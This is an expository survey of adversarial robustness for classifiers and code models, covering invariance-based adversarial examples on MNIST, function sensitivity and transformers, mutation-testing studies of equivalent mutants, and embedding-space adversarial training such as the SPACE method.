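In the paper on local queries, Gourdeau and colleagues let the learner request the correct label of any string near its examples, but the total number of examples and requests still grows exponentially with the number of edits. A stronger query confirms that the classifier is right throughout a ball or returns a string on which it is wrong. For several kinds of rule, this makes learning possible under any distribution. The ball has to be as large as the adversary's, because with a smaller one learning is again impossible for many kinds of rule. Running one edited program at a time corresponds to the weaker query, which requests a single label.

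Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any classifier, however it was produced. If all $n$-bit strings are equally likely and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an adversary who can flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise the error to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. These numbers don't apply to programs, which are far from uniformly distributed, and most of which become invalid when tokens change at random. The argument about the two bits that always agree does apply to programs, because it requires only a gap in the data.

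### When people change their answer and the network does not

A classifier with a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 can still be wrong about edited inputs, because its prediction may stay the same when the correct label changes. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input, like the 3 they turned into a 5, an invariance-based adversarial example. The edit must stay within a set bound, and the edited input must still have a recognisable label.

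To make many such images, they took 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. For each digit, their program found the most similar image of a different digit in the collection, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original to look more like it. One version of the attack could change a few pixels by any amount, and its successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 pixels. Another could change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

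On 98 of the 100 unaltered images every labeller gave the same answer, so the task itself was easy. Tramèr and colleagues then compared the networks' predictions with people's new labels, using only images on which most people's answer had changed:

| Change allowed | Attacks that changed people's answer | Ordinary network agrees with people | Five robust networks agree with people |
|---|---|---|---|
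| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% to 27% |

The robust networks, which were built to ignore small changes, did worse than the ordinary network in every row. However, the samples are small, and some of the robust networks were not designed for changes of that kind or size. The ordinary network was also unreliable, with 33% agreement in the middle row.

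The clearest case is a network proved to keep the right answer on at least 87% of test images when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. On all 100 images from the automatic attack at that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand within the same limit, and on those the network agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered only whether the network keeps the original label $c(x)$, and people gave many of the altered images a different label $c(z)$.

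### Why one distance cannot serve both purposes

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this dilemma is general. Suppose the smallest change that alters an input's correct label is smaller than some other change that leaves the label alone. Training a classifier to ignore changes only up to the smaller size may still let the larger, harmless change cause an error. Training it to ignore changes beyond that size makes it also ignore the one that alters the correct label.

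The number of changed tokens in a program does not determine whether its correct label changes. One changed token can reverse every output of `isEqual`, while three can leave them all unchanged. A classifier that ignores all one-token edits is wrong about the reversed function, and making it react to them does not stop it from wrongly changing its label after the harmless three-token edit.

A perfect distance would solve the problem by placing every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could correctly classify any new input by looking up the nearest labelled example.

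In their experiments, networks trained to ignore larger changes agreed less often with people, as the dilemma predicts, but even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network. The researchers suggest that the data are partly responsible. MNIST contains neat, centred digits and few of the in-between shapes that an attack produces, so a network can learn a crude feature that predicts the label well and survives large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training images, agreement with people improved, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

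It is less certain how far the trade-off extends beyond digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which anyone had trained strongly robust networks. They also cite a contrary finding by Engstrom and colleagues that in a robust network it is hard to find two pictures of different things with nearly the same internal representation. They reply that their result concerns the final label after a limited change, so both findings can hold. According to Gourdeau's thesis, Chowdhury and Urner proposed in 2022 that the required stability should vary from input to input. This avoids a single radius, but it still requires knowing where the labels change.

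### Counting the edits that matter

Both risks depend only on whether a troublesome edit exists, not on how many there are. When one bit can be changed, a perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is the share of inputs that have at least one label-changing neighbour. This risk is the same for parity as for the task of reporting a string's first bit, even though flipping any of the $n$ bits changes the label in parity and only one flip does so in the first-bit task. The risks are equal because every string has at least one label-changing neighbour in both tasks.

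The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. It is $n$ for parity and 1 for the first-bit task. The majority function, which outputs whether a string has more ones than zeros, has an average sensitivity of about 8 on strings of 101 bits, because in most strings flipping one bit doesn't change the majority. *Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (2020) defines block sensitivity as the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the output.

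Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted this to language. Words have many possible replacements, most of them absurd in context, so they weighted each replacement by how likely it is. With labels $-1$ and $1$, the block sensitivity of a labelling $c$ at a text $x$ is

$$bs(c,x) = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}\big(c(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P_i\big)$$

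Here $P_1, \dots, P_k$ divide the text into separate groups of words. Each variance is 0 if plausible replacements for a group never change the label, and 1 if half of them do.

They illustrate this with two film reviews. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93, because replacing one adjective usually produces another compliment. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, because three separate edits can each make it negative, such as replacing "funny" with "bleak". Sensitivity also varies between tasks. It is low for judging the tone of a review. Among the fifteen tasks they studied, it was highest for deciding whether one text implies another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and what a pronoun refers to. For example, a passage about Steve Jobs leaving his company implies that he worked for Apple, and they found five separate places where a replacement removes that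 implication.

To estimate these sensitivities, they had a language model propose replacements and a strong classifier label the results, so the estimates could have reflected the classifier's mistakes rather than the task. To check, they asked people to relabel samples from two of the tasks. The classifier matched the most common human answer only 72% of the time on the implication task, but sensitivities computed from human labels correlated with the automatic ones at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for implication. In a second experiment, thirty people looked for separate places in a text where an edit would change its label, and they found more in the implication task.

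Tasks with higher sensitivity tended to be harder for simple models. Across tasks, sensitivity had a correlation of $-0.71$ with how much a model that averages word embeddings improved over guessing, and $-0.82$ for a recurrent network without pretraining. For RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, the correlation was close to zero.

All fifteen tasks were in English, but the same count is possible for a program. For example, `isEqual` returns false on the inputs 3 and 5. Changing any one of four tokens can make it return true: `==` can become `!=`, the final `false` can become `true`, or either name in the comparison can become the other, so that a number is compared with itself. If the task is to give the type of the result, none of these edits changes the label, so sensitivity depends on both the code and the question.

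### Why transformers find sensitive functions hard

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can compute parity in principle, and researchers have built one by hand that does, but training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that if a transformer computes a function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even a tiny random change to its parameters will, on average, change its output substantially on long inputs. The parameter settings that compute such a function are isolated, surrounded by settings that compute something less sensitive. Parity is such a function, but majority and the first-bit task are not.

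They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the effect of small parameter changes rose steadily with length, while for less sensitive functions it stayed orders of magnitude lower. They also trained networks on part of a random function of 10 bits and used them to predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones. A network with this tendency will sometimes give the same answer even though the correct label has changed, which is the same failure as with the altered digits.

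Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each answer depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that, with this method, the effect of parameter changes increased little at lengths of around 300. Running a loop line by line is similar, since each new value of `s` in `total` depends only on the old value and the current entry. A model that has to output the final result at once must compute a much more sensitive function than one that traces the program.

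The theorem covers only very long inputs and networks that read the whole input at once, whereas most language models read from left to right. It also concerns the set of possible solutions and does not prove what training will do. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on it, arguing that functions that combine more bits need larger parameters and have a more sharply curved training loss. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), other recent work finds that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness. This finding is encouraging only for edits that don't change the label.

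### Choosing a set without label-changing edits

The two definitions can conflict only if the perturbation set contains edits that change the correct label. If every $z$ in the set has $c(z) = c(x)$, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", then $h(z) \neq c(x)$ and $h(z) \neq c(z)$ are equivalent. The two risks are then equal, and a perfect classifier scores 0 on both. The objection to perturbing keywords therefore holds when the set includes free keyword swaps that change the label for the task, but not when label-changing edits have already been filtered out.

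Researchers who work on code can do such filtering because they can choose which edits to allow instead of using a ball. They can allow renaming of local variables, however many tokens that changes, and exclude the single swap from `==` to `!=`. This avoids the dilemma of Tramèr and colleagues, which arises from using one radius for every kind of edit. Their proof about perfect distances does not rule this out either, because a distance has to rank all pairs of inputs correctly, whereas a tester needs only some edits that provably keep the label, and programming languages have many. Researchers who edit graphs can restrict the allowed edits in the same way.

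A definition that Diochnos and colleagues attribute to Suggala and colleagues has much the same effect without filtering the set in advance. It counts an error only if the prediction on the edited input differs from both the old and the new correct label. On a task with two labels, this can happen only when the correct label has stayed the same, so label-changing edits never count as errors. However, the tester must again know $c(z)$.

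Restricting the set does not make robust learning easy. A construction in the 2019 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues takes any problem that is hard to learn, repeats every bit $2k+1$ times, and adds the correct answer at the end of the string. An adversary who may flip $k$ bits can't change the correct label, because a majority of each group of copies survives. An ordinary learner can just read the last bit, but a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem because the adversary may flip that bit. A code model could similarly rely on a function's name if the name reveals the function's purpose.

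A test set restricted to label-preserving edits also can't reveal a classifier that reacts too little. Suppose a network classifies functions as safe or unsafe based only on which library functions they call. It may be accurate on ordinary data, and renaming variables will never change its predictions, so it gets an excellent robustness score. But its prediction will also stay the same when someone makes a function unsafe by changing `<` to `<=` in a bounds check. Only a test that changes the correct label and checks that the prediction changes too can expose this failure.

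## Experiments that alter one token and run the program

A perturbation set that lets any token replace any other is useful only if many of the resulting programs still behave like the original. Several research groups have made thousands of small edits and run the edited programs, mostly for other purposes, such as comparing programming languages or finding gaps in a program's tests. Their main figures for the share of edits that were harmless range from about 3% to 37% because they chose different edits and counted differently.

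### Random edits in ten languages

Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas (2012), in *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing*, wanted to know which languages catch typing errors. Their opening example comes from Project Mercury, an early American space programme, where a period in place of a comma made a Fortran program's results too inaccurate for longer orbital missions. (Fortran ignored spaces, so `DO I=1.10` didn't start a loop. It set a variable named `DOI` to 1.10.)

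The experiment used 136 programs in ten languages, the longest of them 118 lines. The programs solve 14 small tasks, such as printing the song "99 Bottles of Beer" or flattening nested lists, and come from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same task in many languages. A script split each program into tokens, made one random edit, compiled the result or checked its syntax, ran it for up to five seconds and compared its output with the original program's. It attempted this 400 times per program for each of five kinds of edit.

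Of the 261,667 edited programs, 90,166 passed compilation or the syntax check, and the other 66% were rejected before running. Another 11% of all edited programs crashed or ran out of time. Of the 60,126 that ran to the end, 41,870 (16% of all edited programs) gave a wrong output and 18,256 (7%) gave the original output.

The share of edited programs that produced wrong output varied widely by language, from 36% in PHP to 10% in C# and 8% in C++. Languages such as C++ and Java check before a program runs that every name exists and every value has a suitable type. When the script replaced one name with another, 5.7% of the Java programs still compiled and 3.9% ran to the end. In Python, 45.0% passed the syntax check but only 16.8% ran to the end, because Python looks up names while the program is running, as with the misspelled `brake`.

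The kind of edit mattered even more. These are averages over the ten languages, and the last column is the difference between the two before it:

| Edit | Passed compilation or syntax check | Ran to the end | Wrong output | Original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number goes up or down by 1 | 97.0% | 76.3% | 60.1% | 16.2% |
| Another name or keyword replaces a name or keyword | 31.1% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
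| A token of the same category replaces a token | 30.8% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 6.1% |
| A random byte replaces a character | 15.7% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Any other token replaces a token | 12.9% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 3.3% |

Changing 10 to 11 doesn't normally cause a compile error, so nearly all the number edits compiled, and most of them changed the output. Random token swaps gave few wrong outputs, mainly because few of the edited programs ran.

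This table doesn't give a separate rate for keywords because the script counted reserved words as identifiers. Replacing `while` with `x` went into the same row as replacing `x` with `y`. The row for tokens of the same category doesn't isolate operators either, because it combines them with names and numbers.

The 7% of edits without effect may also include programs that are not equivalent to the originals, because Spinellis and colleagues had no test suites and compared only one output per program. One run is enough to check a program that prints a fixed song, but an edited function that flattens lists might still go wrong on a list that nobody tried.

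### Why another experiment found far more harmless edits

The results in *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) look quite different. Schulte, Fry and colleagues edited 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of C, and 36.8% of the edited versions still passed all their tests. They conclude that software is much less brittle than programmers tend to believe.

Most of the gap comes from edits that stop the program from compiling. Both groups count these edits as harmful, but such edits make up two thirds of the total for Spinellis and colleagues. Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole statements, or whole instructions in compiler-generated assembly code. Moving a legal statement usually leaves the program legal, but putting a random token in the middle of a statement usually makes it illegal.

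In the ten-language experiment, 20% of the altered programs that compiled gave the original output. For C alone, the share was roughly a third, judging from the published percentages. The closest comparison is an experiment on four short sorting programs, also from Rosetta Code, in which an average of 29% of the source edits were harmless. The two experiments don't contradict each other, though some of the agreement must be luck because the edits were so different.

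Whole-statement edits can be harmless in ways that token edits rarely are. Quicksort, for example, splits a list and sorts each part by calling itself twice. Swapping those two calls changes only the order of the work. On the other hand, two choices lowered the group's figure. The group edited only code that the tests execute, and it counted variants that compiled to the same optimised machine code as one.

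Weak tests can also make a harmful edit look harmless. When Schulte and colleagues checked only that an edited bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of the edits passed. With their proper tests, which check the sorted output, 27.3% of the source edits passed. Across the whole experiment, the share of edits that passed averaged 26.7% for the sorting programs, 29.8% for benchmark programs with up to 13,494 tests each, and 43.7% for ordinary software, whose tests executed well under half of the statements on average. Better tests lower this share, but it never fell below 21%.

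To see what the remaining edits did, they examined 35 harmless variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spaces or line breaks. The tests ignored these differences, but Spinellis and colleagues would have counted them as wrong output. Two more changed how the program returns. The other 21 differed only internally, for example by computing something twice or leaving a different value in a variable that the program never reads again.

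If behaviour means a program's output, 14 of these 35 edits changed it. Schulte and colleagues also count changes to the program's internal steps, and by that standard at least 29 of the variants are not equivalent to the original. But if the label is the program's purpose, all 35 edits preserve it.

### Mutation testing

Programmers also make small edits on purpose to check whether their tests would detect a mistake. In mutation testing, a tool edits copies of a program using rules called mutation operators, such as "replace `==` with another comparison". Each edited copy is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

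Suppose a programmer tests `isEqual` on the pairs (3, 3) and (5, 3). The mutant with `!=` gets both wrong, so it dies. The mutant with `<=` returns true for (3, 3) and false for (5, 3), just like the original, so it survives. Its survival points to a missing test, and the pair (3, 5) would kill it.

Some mutants survive every possible test because they are equivalent to the original. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for killing a mutant. A test has to reach the edited code, the edit has to change the program's state there, and that change has to affect something the test can observe. When `x < 0` becomes `x <= 0` in the `continue` version of `total`, any list of integers that contains a zero meets the first two conditions, but no list meets the third.

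The largest collection of results comes from Google. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, report on 16.9 million mutants in ten languages, of which existing tests killed 87.5%. The share that survived depended only modestly on the operator:

| Edit | Example | Mutants that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a logical connector | `a && b` becomes `a \|\| b` or just `a` | 16.3% |
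| Replace a comparison | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` or `true` | 14.7% |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 13.5% |
| Delete a block of statements | | 12.7% |
| Insert a unary operator | `b` becomes `!b` | 9.6% |

The tool made these mutants only on lines that a programmer had just changed and that some test executed, with at most one mutant per line. It also skipped code that developers had said was not worth testing, such as logging statements. Edits to logging would probably have survived more often, so the kill rate for code in general is likely lower.

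### How many mutants are equivalent

Mutants that survive the tests are either equivalent to the original program or different in a way the tests missed, and telling the two apart takes further work. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent.

Kushigian and colleagues arrived at a lower figure by judging 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand. They spent over 160 hours on it, about five minutes per mutant, and one mutant took more than an hour. They estimate that 1.84% to 5.24% of mutants are equivalent, depending on the project, with a median of 2.97%. (The sample itself contained 215 equivalent mutants, or 11%, because they deliberately drew many of them from the survivors and corrected for this afterwards.)

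The choice of mutation operators explains part of the difference. Some older tools replaced an expression with its absolute value, which has no effect when the expression can never be negative, and modern tools have dropped that operator. Readers can also confuse the share of all mutants that are equivalent with the share of surviving mutants that are. Kushigian and colleagues point out that if 5% of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80%, equivalent mutants make up 25% of the survivors.

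This estimate is probably the best so far of how often a small edit that compiles changes a program's behaviour. The figure is about 97% for these Java projects. It rests on human judgement instead of a particular set of tests, but it covers only seven projects in one language. It also treats a mutant that only runs slower as equivalent to the original program.

Their data also show how much a good test suite can miss. In a mathematics library, the tests failed to detect 47,124 of 200,147 mutants. Only an estimated 5,946 mutants are equivalent to the original program, so roughly 41,000 of the undetected ones behave differently from it on some input. Even at the top of the study's margin of error, that would be true of more than three quarters of the undetected mutants.

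A language model can help identify some of the mutants that aren't equivalent to the original program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) starts from 60,780 mutants of three Python libraries and discards those that existing tests kill. It keeps a survivor only if a language model can write, within eight attempts, a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. Such a test proves that the mutant isn't equivalent. A mutant discarded after eight failed attempts may still be equivalent or not.

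### Recognising equivalent mutants

If a tool could reliably detect equivalent mutants, researchers could add only the keyword and operator edits that preserve a program's behaviour to a perturbation set. Program equivalence is undecidable, so no tool can do this for every program, but one that worked for some programs could still help.

The safest way to show that an edited program is equivalent to the original is to compile both and compare the machine code. If the code is identical, the programs are equivalent, unless the compiler has a bug. But in the Java projects that Kushigian and colleagues studied, two variants of this method found only 3.3% and 5.1% of the equivalent mutants. Their own tool found about 29% with ten targeted checks that use facts such as which values an expression can take and what Java's standard library guarantees.

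Shu and colleagues compared compilers, trained classifiers and language models on 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs, each consisting of an original function and a mutant. They trained the classifiers on half of the pairs and tested every method on the other half. Their main measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most members of a class and is usually right when it names that class. They average it over the two classes, "equivalent" and "not equivalent". The two constant answers in this table are calculations from the make-up of the test data, added for comparison:

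| Method | F1 on C | F1 on Java |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "equivalent" | 45.4% | 13.1% |
| Always answer "not equivalent" | 14.3% | 45.9% |
| Best comparison of compiled code | 10.1% | 50.8% |
| Best conventional classifier | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| Neural network that reads syntax trees | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4, with instructions but no examples | 19.4% | 53.6% |
| Best model with instructions only or three examples | 59.5% | 60.5% |
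| Best language model with further training on the C and Java pairs together | 92.8% | 87.6% |

The compiler scores look worse than they should because many programs failed to compile in the experimenters' setup, and the experimenters counted each failure as a wrong answer. When they gave the affected pairs a random answer instead, the C score rose from 10.1% to 47.2%. When they treated the failures as "not equivalent" and used the ordinary measure of precision, every "equivalent" verdict was correct.

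Without further training, the language models did little better than they would have by giving the same answer every time. On C, GPT-4 scored close to what a model would get by always answering "not equivalent". These scores probably understate what current models can do, because the newest models in the comparison date from 2024 and none were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

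The specially trained models' high scores may not carry over to new code. Shu and colleagues divided the pairs at random, and all the Java pairs come from 19 programs, so the models will have trained on other mutants of the functions they were tested on. The proportion of equivalent mutants is also unusual, at 83% in the C data and 15% in the Java data.

That matters a great deal to anyone using such a model as a filter. Suppose a model accepts 90% of equivalent mutants and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. If 30 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent, roughly the rate in real Java code, the model would accept 27 of them and about 48 mutants that change the program's behaviour. Most of the filtered set would be edits the researcher wanted to exclude. A compiler comparison would accept only one or two of the 30 equivalent mutants, but none of the others.

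Shu and colleagues also sorted 129 mistakes by the language models. The largest group, of 37 mistakes, involved operators such as `++` and `--`, which change a variable as a side effect. In one case, the mutant subtracted one from a distance before storing it, and the model judged the two versions equivalent. Another 41 mistakes, spread over smaller groups, involved replacing one comparison operator with another. In 33 of these, the two comparisons partially overlapped, as when `>=` becomes `==`. Only eight involved opposites or mirror images, such as `>=` becoming `<` or `<=`.

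In one example of partial overlap, from collision-avoidance software for aircraft, the original checks that the vertical separation is at least a set minimum, and the mutant checks that it is exactly the minimum. The model labeled them equivalent, perhaps because the two texts are similar. In 32 other mistakes the answer depended on something earlier in the function, such as a limit on a variable's value, and 19 required some algebra.

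The C results by operator also show the lowest accuracy on comparisons. The best model trained on C alone was correct on every inserted absolute value and 96.1% of inserted `++` and `--` operators, but on only 83.5% of replaced comparisons.

### Keywords on their own

The experiments so far provide much more data on operators, numbers and whole statements than on keywords, although tools for mutating keywords have existed for a long time. *Mutation operators for ANSI C* defines one mutation operator that turns `break` into `continue` and another that does the reverse. The Python tools MutPy and mutmut make the same swap. But neither the ten-language experiment nor Google's report gives a separate rate for it, and Google's five mutation operators don't include it.

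The documentation for mutmut warns that this swap can be harmless. If a programmer used `break` only to save time, the mutant "runs fine" but more slowly, as in `has_negative`. The warning shows that such cases occur in practice, but not how common they are.

Swapping `and` and `or` in Python is a keyword edit, and the closest available figure for it is Google's result for logical connectors. Tests killed about 84% of the connector mutants across all ten languages, and about 87% of the Python mutants across all operators. Petrović and colleagues don't report Python connectors separately, and their connector operator also replaces the whole condition with `true`, `false` or one of its halves. It seems likely that most swaps of `and` and `or` change behaviour, but 84% can't be taken as the rate for that swap alone.

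Li and colleagues are certainly right that altering a keyword can change what a program does, and related edits suggest that it usually does. These studies did not measure how often this happens for each keyword.

### From a changed output to a changed label

If a program depends on chance or the time of day, a different output on the same input doesn't prove that an edit changed its behaviour. Time limits can also lead to misclassified edits. Spinellis and colleagues counted any program still running after five seconds as a failure, although it might have printed the original output if given more time.

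When the task is to predict a program's output, running the altered program also gives the new label, so mutants are useful for testing models on that task. When the question is about a program's purpose or defects, a changed output is not enough to show that the label has changed, as in the example of the bubble sorts with different spacing.

An edit can also change a program's label without changing its test results. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back a test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed all the other tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a held-back test, and the variants repaired 12 of the 55 bugs in total. Only 3% of these repairs changed the line that contained the bug. If the label records whether a program has a particular bug, such a repair changes the correct label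 from yes to no, but the tests available when the edit was made did not detect the change.

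## Training code models on perturbed embeddings

The experiments in the last section replaced whole tokens and ran the edited programs. Li and colleagues made their claim about keywords in a setting where they trained networks on code with slightly shifted embeddings, without replacing any token. Whether such a shift can change the correct label depends on how far the vectors move and what a shifted vector represents.

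### How the training works

Adversarial training on code usually searches a set of permitted edits for the most harmful one. The embedding version searches for a harmful shift instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $E(x)$ contains the embeddings of all the tokens in $x$, and $\delta$ adds a number to each of their entries. The length of $\delta$, written $\|\delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, so the permitted shifted embeddings form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $E(x)$.

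Finding the worst combination of token replacements can mean trying a great many of them. Finding a bad shift is much cheaper, because the loss changes smoothly with $\delta$. A trainer can compute the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and take a step of length $\eta$ that way:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \eta\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ leaves a shift unchanged if it is inside the ball and otherwise scales it back to the surface. Suppose the gradient always points along (0.6, 0.8), each step has length 0.5 and the ball has radius 1. Two steps reach the surface at (0.6, 0.8). A third would reach (0.9, 1.2), and the projection scales the shift back to (0.6, 0.8).

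The method came to text from image recognition. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, shifting each review's embeddings by a single gradient step of length $\epsilon$. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average and spread, because the network could otherwise have made them so large that the shifts no longer mattered.

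Ordinary training gave an error rate of 7.39%. Training on worst-case shifts reduced it to 6.21%, while training on random shifts reduced it only to 7.20%. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so random noise hardly raises the loss.

They proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, of discouraging it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. They did not present it as a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker who submits text can't normally reach the embedding layer.

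The shifts were also small. With 256 numbers per embedding and the rescaling they used, a typical embedding has a length of about 16. They found that a radius of 5 worked well, but that is the size of the shift for the whole review. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, a shift of that size moves each word's embedding by about 0.3, or 2% of its length.

Training on these shifts changed the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth, and the cosine distance between them (one minus their cosine similarity) had grown from 0.361 to 0.463. This makes sense, because a network that must classify everything near "good" as positive and everything near "bad" as negative does better if the two are far apart. So training for stability around each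 word can make a network better at distinguishing words with opposite meanings, and the same might be true of keywords such as `break` and `continue`.

Too much emphasis on stability can still reduce accuracy. Miyato and colleagues also tried a variant that uses no labels and only penalises changes in the network's prediction. On a dataset with few labelled reviews and millions of unlabelled ones, this variant raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suggest that the training had prioritised stability over correct answers.

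### Steering shifts towards real words

A worst-case shift usually doesn't point towards any particular word, so a reader can't tell what it means. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) solved this by allowing only shifts that combine directions towards existing words. For each word in a sentence, they took the ten words with the nearest embeddings and drew a vector of length 1 towards each. The gradient then determined how much weight each vector received. The shift can be read as replacing the original word with the one whose vector has the most weight.

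Restricting the directions didn't reduce accuracy. On film reviews, the error rate was 7.05% with ordinary training, 6.12% with unrestricted shifts and 6.08% with restricted ones.

In one positive review, the strongest direction from the word "better" led to "worse". Sato and colleagues comment that this direction "might change the class label from positive to negative". Their training still kept the label "positive", as adversarial training always does.

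Another of their examples has the same problem, though they don't mention it. The task was to find ungrammatical words, and one sentence contained "practise" where it should have had "play". The method found the direction from "practise" to "play". That replacement would correct the mistake, so the label "error" would no longer be right.

Other replacements didn't change the label. In a negative review, Sato and colleagues replaced the word with the largest shift, changing "this" to "that", and the network's prediction changed to positive. The review was as negative as before, so this is a proper adversarial example. They illustrate both kinds of replacement but don't count how often each occurred.

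In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) call the accidental reversal of a correct label "label-inversion". They suspect that moving every word in a text makes it more likely, so they kept only the largest quarter of the shifts and moved each of those words towards a single neighbour. Clear inversions were rare in the examples they inspected. Test accuracy was 93.54%, compared with 93.58% for both earlier methods and 92.69% without adversarial training. If inverted labels had been lowering accuracy much, removing most of them should have raised it, unless making fewer shifts also made the training less useful.

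For their claim about keywords, Li and colleagues cite experiments by Sato and colleagues, which used only English reviews, encyclopedia entries, news articles and language learners' essays. The experiments show that a harmful direction can lead to a word that would change the label, but not that a small shift in that direction has changed the label.

### What a shifted keyword stands for

A keyword with a shifted vector has no behaviour until someone maps the vector back to a token. Choosing the nearest token, as described earlier, gives the original keyword if the shift is small enough.

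To see when it gives a different keyword, let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of two keywords. The shifted vector $e_a + \delta$ is closer to $e_b$ than to $e_a$ exactly when

$$\delta \cdot (e_b - e_a) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|e_b - e_a\|^2$$

To turn one keyword into another, the shift has to cover more than half the distance between them, measured along the line that joins them. CodeBERT, one of the networks that Li and colleagues trained, has embeddings of 768 numbers. In that many dimensions, a random shift typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given line, so it would have to be about 14 times as long as the distance between the two keywords.

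Even the much better aimed shifts used for text seem to have stayed within this limit. Barham and Feizi observe that, with well-tuned settings, all three methods they compared tended to leave each shifted vector closer to its original word than to any other, so the nearest-token rule would usually still return the original word.

Sato and colleagues used a different rule, under which a shifted word counts as the word it is moved toward, however short the shift is. Moving "better" 1% of the way to "worse" then counts as "worse". This helps explain what a network is sensitive to, but it makes label flips look possible at any shift size. The claim that small shifts of keywords flip labels is plausible under this rule, but under the nearest-token rule it holds only if two keywords lie very close together.

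The distances between keyword embeddings depend on the network. The flattened plot of smart-contract tokens described earlier doesn't give these distances, but they are easy to compute for any model with public weights. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* looked up the nearest neighbours of prompt tokens in three such coding models, whose embedding tables also contain `break`, `continue` and `<`. Training can move these vectors, as it moved "good" and "bad", so a researcher would have to measure the distances in the network whose embeddings are perturbed.

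### How SPACE works

Li and colleagues' method, SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings), restricts the general method by shifting only the embeddings of identifiers and applying the same shift to every occurrence of a given identifier.

In the function `total`, which adds up a list, the variable `x` occurs three times: where the loop takes an entry, where the function compares it with zero, and where the function adds the entry to the sum. SPACE applies the same shift to `x` in all three places. The words `for`, `if` and `break`, the operators and the number 0 keep their original embeddings. If each occurrence had its own shift, the network would receive three different vectors for one variable, much as if a programmer had renamed it inconsistently. If the tokenizer splits a long name into pieces, each piece has its own part of the shift.

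For each batch of training functions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the shift of every identifier to zero.
2. Copy the shifts to all occurrences, run the network and compute the loss with the original label.
3. Compute two gradients, one for the network's parameters and one for the shifts.
4. Move each identifier's shift one step in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back into the ball if necessary.
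5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then update the network once with the average of its parameter gradients.

For defect detection, Li and colleagues used three rounds and a step length of 0.0005. The network trained on unshifted code in the first round and on code shifted by two steps in the third, so no identifier's embedding moved more than 0.001 from its original position during training.

### What the 2022 experiments found

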